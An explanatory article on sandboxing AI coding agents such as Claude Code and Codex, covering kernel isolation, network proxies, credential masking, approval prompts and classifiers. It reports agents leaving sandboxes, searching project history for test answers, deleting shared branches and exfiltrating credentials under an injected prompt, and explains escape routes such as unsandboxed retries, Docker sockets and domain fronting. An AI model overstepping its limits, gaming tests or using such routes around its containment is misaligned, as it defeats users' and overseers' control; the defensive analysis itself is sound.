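# Sandboxing coding agents: process isolation, filesystem scope and per-user instances

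## Why an agent that runs shell commands needs limits from the operating system

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. These agents usually run on a developer's own computer, with the same access as the person who started them. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced from outside a program, on the files, network addresses and system functions it can use. Web browsers and cloud providers have used sandboxes for years to run code they do not trust. Coding agents are a new use for sandboxes, because a model now chooses most of the commands that run on a developer's machine.

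### From text to a running process

A language model only produces text. To run a command, the model in a coding agent writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and the command that starts a project's tests. The agent program around the model reads this request and acts on it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agent programs and found very different designs for this step. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, passes everything to a single shell call. Claude Code has 43 separate tools, each with its own validation and permission check. Mistral Vibe parses a shell command's structure before launching it. Once any of these programs launches a command, the operating system takes over its execution.

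A process is a running program with its own memory and list of open files. It cannot access the disk or the network directly. To open a file or make a connection, it sends a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out the request or refuses it. The kernel decides mainly by checking which user account the process belongs to. An agent that a developer starts runs under that developer's account, as does every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly. The kernel keeps no record of who wrote a command, and the same command produces the same system calls from the same account whether the developer typed it or the model generated it.

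Each new process also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named text values such as a search path or a password. Many developers keep cloud access keys in these variables.

Suppose a developer called Ana asks her agent to fix a bug in an online shop whose code sits in `/home/ana/shop`. The agent edits two files and runs the test suite. The suite loads a package that the project downloaded from a public registry some weeks ago, and the package starts a script of its own. Neither Ana nor the model has read that script. Without a sandbox it runs with everything Ana's account may do, and it could reach:

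- her other projects elsewhere under `/home/ana`, including work for other clients;
- her SSH keys (which log her in to other machines), her cloud credentials and her tokens for code-hosting sites;
- the environment variables it inherits, which may include the key the agent uses to call its model;
- her shell's startup file, which runs whenever she opens a terminal, so that a change there outlives the test run;
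- the network, meaning any outside address and also services on her own machine, such as a development database.

The kernel would still block the script's access to other people's files and most system settings. But this protects little on a developer's laptop, where nearly everything of value belongs to Ana.

Attackers have used this route repeatedly. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a worm that got into more than 500 packages on npm, the largest JavaScript registry. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, sent them out, and used stolen registry access to publish itself in more packages. On March 31, 2026, two releases of Axios, a common library for web requests, pulled in a dependency that installed a remote-control program. In *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts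 Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), CISA advised anyone affected to replace cloud keys, SSH keys and tokens. Kovacs's *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that in November, two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole Azure and GitHub credentials whenever Python started.

A bad package poses the same risk whether a developer or an agent runs the tests, but an agent runs more commands. A session may involve hundreds, and nobody reads most of them closely.

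### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when a user tells the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds cases from an internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help and went further than the user wanted. The results can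 still be serious. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox and onto the internet, and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Outside attack includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a project's README file. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material as one run of text, and has no reliable way to identify which part carries authority. Outside attack also includes conventional attacks, such as the script in Ana's package. The model never reads that script, so even a model that resisted every injection would still run the tests.

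*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. A wrong action by the model was a cause in 130 reports, and prompt injection was a cause in 21. The second figure probably understates attacks, because a developer is more likely to notice a deleted directory than a stolen key. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project directory. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent.

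Whatever its source, harm to Ana's machine has to pass through system calls from her account. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, builds on this point by separating what a model is persuaded to decide from what the operating system allows. Without limits, even a well-behaved model can do damage. If the operating system refuses a harmful action, the model cannot carry it out, even if it has been hijacked. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, take the same position. They compare the model to a user whom a stranger may trick into installing malware, and argue that the protections have to hold anyway. They tested general-purpose assistants rather than coding agents, but their argument applies to both.

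### Approval prompts

An alternative to operating system limits is the approval prompt, which requires the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its main defence. The agent could read files freely but needed permission to write files, run shell commands or use the network.

Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove that users stopped reading the prompts, although people often treat it as proof. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a perfectly attentive reviewer might also approve 93% or more. Judging how well users review commands requires knowing how many dangerous ones they approved.

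Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate and has better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Developers on their own machines may well do better, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and low stakes do not easily explain that decline.

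Even if Ana read the prompt carefully, it would lack the information she needs. It shows a command that does run the tests, but it doesn't show the script in the package. Zhong and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which a routine build command triggers a hidden script that reads the developer's SSH key. They found 31 reports in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information, and 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

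Automatic rules that match a command's text have the same weakness, because many different commands can have the same effect. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

### Training the model to refuse

Model developers also train their models to resist injected instructions, with good results. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the rate was 5 to 6%. In a later evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models that also had a classifier checking their actions. But the attackers had tuned those attempts against Opus 4.7, so the result is weak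 evidence of how well the newer models would resist an attacker who keeps adapting to them.

All these numbers concern instructions in material the agent reads. In a controlled exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, the instructions were instead in a prompt that a researcher emailed to an employee with a friendly request to run it. Most of the prompt looked like ordinary set-up work, but one step asked Claude to read the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of those runs.

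The result comes from repeating one prompt, so it shows that this prompt worked reliably on the model of the day, but not how many deceptive prompts would work or how often employees fall for such emails. It is still strong evidence about why training failed here. The model's defences target actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A wary contractor might have balked at that step, but plenty of people would not. Two operating system limits would have stopped the theft regardless of how the model interpreted the request. A filesystem boundary could have kept the credentials file out of reach, and an egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may connect to, could have refused the connection.

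### What a boundary leaves to approvals and classifiers

A sandbox does not make approvals or model-based checks redundant. The sandbox for Ana's agent has to permit changes in `/home/ana/shop`, because the agent works there, so it also lets the agent destroy a week of uncommitted code. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 58% of the cases involved no harm outside the project. An agent may also misuse credentials it legitimately needs over a connection the sandbox allows.

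A classifier, a second model that reviews each proposed action, can help a good deal here. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the commands that the paid testers had seen. Anthropic also lists actions that auto mode has stopped inside the company, including two that a limit on files would not have caught. One agent was about to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed, and another tried to get full administrative rights when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

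When Anthropic first described the classifier, it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine cases, so the rate is rough) and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Anthropic has strengthened it since. A more basic gap is that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not file contents or command output, which Anthropic removes so that hostile text cannot influence its decisions. It therefore cannot detect malicious code inside an installed package, and its default rules allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists. It would most likely allow Ana's test command, which would be the right decision given the information it has. When the script then tries to read Ana's SSH key, only the kernel can block it.

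Sandboxes can get in the way of an agent's work, which partly explains why people do without them. In 41 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work, for instance because it blocked test suites or builds. Several agents then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that suits the work reduces interruptions instead. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which leaves users more attention for the remaining ones.

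### Families of isolation

Operating systems offer several ways to isolate a program. The most important difference between them is which kernel handles the program's system calls, because a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape.

The oldest method is to give the agent its own user account. If Ana creates a second account and runs the agent under it, her machine's ordinary kernel blocks the agent from any file that she has closed to other users. She can then give it temporary access to specific resources. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for a developer's laptop that lets the agent's account use the graphics card only during a session. Separate accounts give only coarse control, however. They do not normally restrict network access, every account can read many of the files on a typical system, and Ana has to set permissions so that she and the agent can both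 edit the shop's code.

A finer method attaches rules to a process. Before starting a command, the agent program gives the kernel a list of directories the new process may read or write, and sometimes a list of system calls it may make. The kernel applies these rules to that process and everything it starts. On Linux, Landlock does this for files and seccomp for system calls; macOS has a similar facility, Seatbelt. The process still runs under Ana's account and relies on the host's kernel, and she can set this up without administrator rights. Speed is another advantage. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool of this kind, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, on the reasoning that a container is excessive for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. Once a process is running, its Landlock rules can be tightened but not loosened. This is good for security, but if a build turns out to need another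 directory, the agent program has to start the command again.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, running on the host's kernel. It can hide Ana's other projects altogether, whereas rules on a process only forbid access to them. Docker is the best-known tool, and Bubblewrap builds a lighter version around a single command. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on clusters of machines, points out that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape because the container and the host share a kernel. The software that sets up containers can also fail. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw, since repaired, in a component called runc, which left a reference to a host directory open to the container. Rashidi also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited container weaknesses that researchers had planted.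 gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary application, between the container and the host. This kernel handles the container's system calls, so fewer parts of the host's kernel are open to attack, but programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

Language runtimes enforce limits inside the program that executes the code. WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers also run, is the usual example. Code in such a runtime cannot make system calls directly and can use only the functions the runtime provides. The runtime is a process on the host's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes whatever its account can reach, unless some other limit confines it. Pirch and colleagues examined an assistant called IronClaw that runs some of its tools this way, with access to the workspace and a list of permitted addresses. The method suits small tools written for it, but not Ana's test suite,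 which starts compilers, shell scripts and whatever else the shop's packages include.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. If Ana runs her tests in one, their system calls go to this guest kernel. A script that takes control of that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, to reach her laptop. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Amazon uses one, Firecracker, to run customers' code in its cloud. An informal survey by Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of people who use coding agents run them in a sandbox. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the attack. Even a separate kernel protects only what stays outside the virtual machine. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox automatically shares the directory where the user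 starts it, and Prasakis openly accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that directory.

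## Claude Code: a sandbox around each shell command

Claude Code's agent program runs with Ana's full access, but it can start each shell command the model requests in a sandbox whose limits the operating system enforces. It creates the sandbox with Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Anthropic published the underlying code as an open-source package, the sandbox runtime, which the catalogue entry *Sandbox Runtime* dates to October 20, 2025.

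The sandbox is off until a user or an administrator turns it on. It does not work on native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands without it. Anthropic often changes the details. Between May and November 2026, it changed who approves a command that leaves the sandbox and whether commands inside the sandbox need approval.

### One command, from request to result

Suppose Ana has turned on the sandbox and her agent needs to run the shop's tests. The model writes a request for the shell tool containing the command `npm test`. Claude Code then has to determine whether the command may run and what it may access.

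Whether it may run depends on Ana's rules and her permission mode. In manual mode, she gets a prompt to approve it. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the command instead. Auto mode became the default in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The auto-allow option lets most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, on the reasoning that the sandbox contains them. Auto-allow used to turn on with the sandbox, but according to Anthropic's settings reference, it has been off by default since version 2.1.324, from November 2026.

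The sandbox limits what the command can access, regardless of how anyone interprets the command's text. By default, the command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories Ana has added, and it can read almost everything on her machine. Claude Code passes these limits to Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, which starts the shell, and the shell starts npm.

When the tests finish, Claude Code sends their output to the model. If the sandbox blocked something, the output usually contains an error, and Claude Code adds the names of any blocked hosts to help the model diagnose the failure. The model runs on servers at Anthropic or another provider, so if a test prints a password, the password leaves Ana's machine even when the test has no network access.

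### Linux: a different view of the machine

Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share. Before it starts Ana's command, it asks the kernel for several of them:

- A user namespace gives Bubblewrap some of an administrator's powers, but only over the new group of processes. This is why Ana can use it without an administrator password.
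- A mount namespace has its own arrangement of directories. Bubblewrap attaches the existing disk as read-only and then attaches `/home/ana/shop` again as writable. A write anywhere else fails with a "Read-only file system" error, even if Ana owns the file.
- A process namespace hides the other programs on the machine. Bubblewrap adds a fresh copy of `/proc`, the directory in which Linux lists running processes, so that the command finds only its own group there.
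- A network namespace has no connection to Ana's network.

Bubblewrap does not copy files, so edits inside the shop's directory change the real code. The arrangement of directories stays the same while the command runs. If Ana permits writes to a directory that does not exist yet, the permission has no effect until she creates it.

User namespaces also carry a risk, because they let ordinary programs use parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators, and attackers have found flaws there. Ubuntu has restricted them since version 24.04, so Ana may have to add an exception for Bubblewrap before the sandbox will start. The exception doesn't extend to the commands Bubblewrap runs.

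By default those commands cannot create user namespaces, which can break browser tests because Chromium builds its own sandbox from them. The `allowNestedUserNamespaces` setting lets commands create them, but Anthropic warns against relying on any of the sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command when this setting is on.

### macOS: rules that the kernel checks

Seatbelt checks a command's requests without changing its view of the machine. The runtime generates a profile, which is a list of rules about the files, connections and system services a process may use. According to the documentation of Crabbox, a third-party tool that supports the runtime, the runtime passes this profile to `sandbox-exec`, a program included with macOS. The kernel attaches the profile to the process before the command's own code starts. After that, the process can open a file only if both the profile and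 the normal permissions of Ana's account allow it. If the profile forbids the request, the kernel returns an "Operation not permitted" error.

Because the kernel checks each request as it arrives, a rule can cover files that did not exist when the process started. According to Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods, when someone runs a whole agent session inside the runtime on macOS, the runtime's ban on changing certain configuration files extends to repositories that the session creates later. On Linux, the runtime lists the banned files only once, at launch, so the ban does not cover files created later.

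On both systems, child processes inherit the limits. npm starts the test runner, which loads the downloaded package, and the package starts its script. The script runs in the same namespaces or under the same profile as npm, and it cannot remove these limits.

However, programs already running outside the sandbox do not inherit its restrictions, and some of them take requests from other programs. Docker is the main example. Its command-line tool only passes instructions through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same computer, to a background service with wide powers over the machine. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host.

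On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks Unix sockets and Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. On Linux, blocking Unix sockets requires a seccomp filter, which Anthropic treats as optional. If the filter is missing, the sandbox still starts but does not block Unix sockets. Claude Code's sandbox panel reports the missing filter, but a user who never opens the panel may not find out.

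### The network proxy

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, its network namespace is isolated from Ana's, and a small relay program carries its traffic through a Unix socket to a proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox on Ana's machine and checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains.

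Claude Code sets environment variables containing the proxy's address, which programs such as npm, curl and git read. A malicious script can ignore them, but it has no other way to reach the network. Most database drivers also ignore the variables, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. On Linux, each command also has its own private localhost, the address programs use to reach their own machine. If the shop's tests use the development database on Ana's laptop, they will not be able to connect to it. She can change the tests to start their own database, or run them outside the sandbox.

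The list of allowed domains starts empty. What happens when a command asks for a new domain depends on the permission mode:

- In manual mode, the connection waits while Claude Code asks Ana. She can allow the host for the session or permanently.
- In auto mode, the model lists the hosts it expects a command to need, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approved list applies to that command alone.
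- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy allows the connection. Only domains on a separate list of forbidden ones stay blocked.

So the mode with the least human review also removes most of the network restrictions. The `strictAllowlist` setting restores them by blocking every host that isn't on the allowlist, in every mode.

Whoever controls an approved domain can point it at any address, including a local one. The proxy therefore looks up the domain name and refuses it if it resolves only to local addresses, which include the one where many cloud servers provide credentials to programs running on them. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

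Early versions of the runtime had a more basic flaw. They did not properly enforce network limits when a policy allowed no domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Sandboxed code could therefore have connected freely under the strictest policy. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

Even a correct proxy usually can't check which account or file a request concerns. Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, and by default the proxy forwards it without decrypting it, so it can check only the host. If Ana allows `github.com` so that her agent can fetch code, the script in her package could use the same permission to upload her files to a stranger's repository.

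The proxy also has to accept the host name that the program supplies. Some hosting services run many sites on the same servers, so a program can name an allowed site openly but address a different one inside the encrypted request, a technique known as domain fronting. Anthropic advises anyone who needs stronger guarantees to substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. That proxy has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to the traffic it handles.

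Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that file limits and network limits depend on each other. A script that can read Ana's SSH keys can upload them if there are no network limits. Without file limits, a script can change a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, where nothing restricts its connections.

### Credentials the command never sees

The default settings let a sandboxed command read Ana's SSH keys and cloud credentials, and only the domain list prevents a script from sending them out. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so Ana has to name each file and environment variable she wants hidden.

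She can deny a credential, which makes the file unreadable or removes the variable. Tools that need it then stop working. Masking is an alternative that keeps them working. Suppose she masks the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it:

1. Claude Code gives each sandboxed command a placeholder in place of the token.
2. A GitHub tool puts the placeholder in its request, as it would the real token, and sends the request to the proxy.
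3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that it is going to `api.github.com`.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.

The command never holds the token, so it cannot log the token or send it to another address. But the proxy now has to decrypt traffic, which it does by presenting its own certificate. The setting for this, `tlsTerminate`, is experimental and does not inspect the traffic's contents. If Ana forgets to turn it on, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the token is not exposed.

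Amazon's cloud services need different treatment because a program uses its secret key to sign the contents of a request instead of sending the key itself. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so the proxy signs the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and those fail.

On Linux, a command that reads a masked file gets a copy with the secret replaced. On macOS, it can't read the file at all, so tools that depend on the file stop working. Ana can also mask only the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning on Linux but leaves the whole file readable. This suits a credential that may be absent, but it is a poor default when the pattern is mistyped, because commands can then read the secret.

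Masking prevents a script from stealing a credential but not from using it. If Ana's registry token had been masked, the npm worm that CISA described could not have stolen it. But if the registry was on her list of allowed domains, the worm could still have published itself in more packages while her tests ran, because the proxy would have added the real token to its requests. A token that can download packages but not publish them would prevent that.

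### What runs outside the sandbox

Apart from running shell commands, most of what Claude Code does happens outside the sandbox. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules, which Claude Code enforces itself. If Ana adds her SSH directory to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, shell commands can't read her keys, but the built-in Read tool may still be able to. A permission rule against reading the directory is safer, because Claude Code applies the rule to the Read tool and also adds the directory to the sandbox's list.

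Some helper programs run with Ana's full access, including hooks and local tool servers. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. Local tool servers give the model extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Both usually come from Ana or her organisation, so they are less of a concern than a command the model has just written. But the model sends instructions to tool servers, and a badly designed server can let it do things the sandbox would have blocked.

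Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, blur this distinction because the model can write them. Processes that mods start run outside the sandbox. According to the November 9 changelog (Anthropic, 2026), mods written by Claude can now turn on without asking in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permissions. This applies even where an administrator has forbidden unsandboxed commands. Auto mode is the default, so on an ordinary installation the model can write code that runs with the user's full access without the user seeing a prompt.

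Ana can also exclude commands from the sandbox. Docker does not work inside it, so a project that uses Docker often needs an exclusion. Claude Code applies an exclusion only if it covers every command in a line, and it still sandboxes some forms of command, such as those that redirect output to a file. These rules limit accidents, but Anthropic describes exclusion as a convenience and not a security boundary. A command such as `docker compose` follows instructions in a project file that the model can edit. Excluding it therefore lets the model control what runs outside the sandbox, though the command may still need approval.

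### Project settings that loaded too early

Hooks were also central to a group of flaws that Anthropic has since fixed. A project can include its own Claude Code settings, and those settings can define hooks. This helps teams give everyone who downloads the project the same checks, but it also lets whoever wrote the project supply commands for other people's machines. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it.

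Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities that let something in a project take effect before the user had answered the trust prompt. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran a hook defined there before showing the prompt. A developer who had downloaded a stranger's code only to review it could have run the stranger's command. The sandbox would not have prevented this, because hooks run outside it.

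Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it interprets or runs a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the local disk.

The fix relies on someone being there to answer the trust prompt. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code never shows the prompt and applies a project's environment variables at startup, though it ignores a long list of risky variables, including those that set where it stores its own files.

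Anthropic has also reduced what project settings can do after the user has trusted a folder. These settings cannot turn off the file limits, mask credentials or make the proxy decrypt traffic. Until version 2.1.285, though, they could let the model retry commands outside the sandbox even if the user had turned this off in their personal settings.

### Defaults that weaken the boundary

Several defaults favour getting work done over keeping commands contained. An organisation can change them through managed settings, which its administrators distribute and developers can't override.

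| Default behaviour | Managed setting that closes it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | `enabled: true` |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable: true` |
| The model may retry a failed command outside the sandbox | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
| Users and projects may add allowed domains | `allowManagedDomainsOnly: true` |
| Users and projects may reopen paths that the organisation has blocked for reading | `allowManagedReadPathsOnly: true` |

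On Linux, a missing package can stop the sandbox from starting, and a developer who has turned the sandbox on may then work for weeks without it. According to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83*, that version added `failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes Claude Code exit with an error if the sandbox can't start. With this setting on, Claude Code won't start on native Windows, so an organisation with Windows machines has to move those users to a Linux environment or exempt them from the setting.

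Some legitimate tools fail inside the sandbox, so Claude Code has a way to retry commands outside it. After a command fails, the model examines the error and may request an unsandboxed retry with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that every such request went through the normal permission process and needed the user's permission. By October, the handling of these requests depended on the mode. In manual mode the user still decides, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs without a prompt.

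Existing permission rules can also approve a retry. If Ana once told Claude Code to allow all `npm` commands without asking, the model can rerun `npm test` outside the sandbox without prompting her. She may have written that rule expecting the commands to stay contained. The script in her package can then escape the sandbox by making the tests fail in a way that leads the model to retry outside it, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the proxy. A separate rule can override the general permission and require a prompt for every retry.

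Anthropic attributes this weakness to the design, in which a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the model from requesting exceptions. If that setting comes from an administrator or the command line, Claude Code also ignores exclusions and other settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox.

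Developers can still exclude commands from the sandbox in their personal settings, and no managed setting prevents this. Commands that a developer types directly into Claude Code also usually run outside the sandbox, but this matters less because the developer could type them into any terminal. The mods that the model writes are a bigger gap for an administrator who wants a strict boundary.

### What the 84% figure measures

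Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, how many tasks it disrupted or how often people let commands run outside it. The announcement also does not include the number of users or the period measured.

A large fall was predictable, because at the time Claude Code ran sandboxed commands without asking. The size of the fall mainly reflects how much of Anthropic's everyday work fits inside the default limits, since a sandbox that blocked most builds would have produced many requests to leave it. But Anthropic's engineers know the tool well and work on their own company's code, so other teams may see a smaller reduction.

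At the reported rate, a session that would have had 50 prompts has eight. Fewer prompts should limit the loss of attention that Anthropic later saw in its paid testers over long sessions.

The figure is less informative about a new installation at the end of 2026. Auto-allow is now off by default, so turning on the sandbox does not by itself remove prompts. In auto mode, the classifier has already replaced most prompts, so the sandbox has fewer to remove. There, the sandbox is mainly useful as a limit that still holds when the classifier makes a mistake.

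### Putting the whole agent inside

Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work, because file tools, hooks and tool servers run outside it. For sessions that skip permission prompts, Anthropic tells users to run the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the open-source sandbox runtime.

The runtime applies the same Seatbelt or Bubblewrap limits to any program. If Ana starts Claude Code through it, the operating system confines the built-in tools, hooks and local tool servers along with the shell commands. Anthropic still labels the runtime a beta research preview, but others have adopted it. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, for example, uses it as the model for confining agent-controlled processes on macOS and Linux, and mentions an early Windows version.

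By default, the runtime is stricter than the built-in sandbox. Without a settings file, it blocks all network access and permits writes only in a few directories of its own. Ana therefore has to allow what the agent needs, including access to her project directory and the model provider's address. If the settings file contains an error, the runtime does not start.

Ana also has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration directory, where it keeps its records. That directory also holds settings, and a session that can change them could add a hook or a tool server. If she later starts Claude Code without the runtime, the addition would run with her full access. The runtime automatically blocks writes to some of the riskiest files, but Anthropic advises users to forbid writes to the remaining configuration paths and to check the writable ones after an unattended run.

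## OpenAI Codex: the working directory as the boundary

OpenAI's Codex works in the terminal, in code editors and as a desktop app. Unlike Claude Code, it runs the model's commands in a sandbox by default. If Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop`, the commands it runs can change files in that directory but not in the rest of her home directory. They can still read most of her other files, and some files inside the directory control programs that run without a sandbox. In 2025, OpenAI fixed a flaw that let the model change where its commands could write.

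### What a command can do and when Codex asks

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox mode and the approval policy. Teaching slides from UT Austin explain that the sandbox mode determines what a command can touch, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes.

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without approval |
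|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit files in the workspace and run commands there, without network access |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do |

The workspace is the project directory plus temporary directories such as `/tmp`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the common approval policies. Under `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. Under `untrusted`, it also asks before running any command that isn't on a trusted list. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

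Ana can change each setting independently. If she combines `workspace-write` with `never`, a command that tries to edit another project fails, and Codex has to find a way to finish the task inside the limits. This suits unattended work, because the sandbox stays in place when the prompts are off. Combining `danger-full-access` with `never` removes both the sandbox and the prompts. OpenAI recommends against this on an ordinary machine, but suggests full access inside a container that already provides the isolation. Even there, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

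When Ana opens a folder under version control, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, probably because mistakes there are harder to undo. With `workspace-write` and `on-request`, Codex runs the shop's tests without asking, but it has to ask Ana before downloading a package because the sandbox blocks the network. That approval deserves more care than most, since installing a package may also run scripts included in it.

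Ana can instead turn on network access for all commands with `network_access`, but that setting alone lets them connect to any address. To limit them to a list of domains, she also has to turn on a separate feature, `network_proxy`. The proxy has no effect on its own because it only filters network access and doesn't grant it.

Codex can also send approval requests to a second model for review, a process OpenAI calls auto-review. Under its policy, the model checks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or cause destructive changes. It refuses actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run.

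The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, so it never checks an ordinary command inside the sandbox, even one that deletes Ana's uncommitted code. Claude Code's auto mode can catch more such mistakes because, by default, its classifier also reviews sandboxed commands.

Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex's safety layer as the most elaborate among the agent programs they compared. It combines command rules, a model reviewer and sandboxes on three operating systems. However, the sandbox's controls don't apply to tool servers and connections to other apps, which have their own. Codex always asks before a tool call that the tool's author has labelled as destructive, but it may not ask if a destructive call lacks that label.

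### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap with a seccomp filter and can fall back on Landlock where Bubblewrap doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex doesn't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. It also rejects policies that its Linux and Windows sandboxes don't support. By default, Claude Code instead runs commands unsandboxed when its sandbox can't start.

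Windows was harder. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recounts that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without limits. OpenAI considered three existing Windows features and rejected them:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. A coding agent may start any compiler, shell or package manager.
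- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex needs to work on the user's real files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include this feature.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the whole project as less trusted, and then any other low-trust program on the machine could have written to it.

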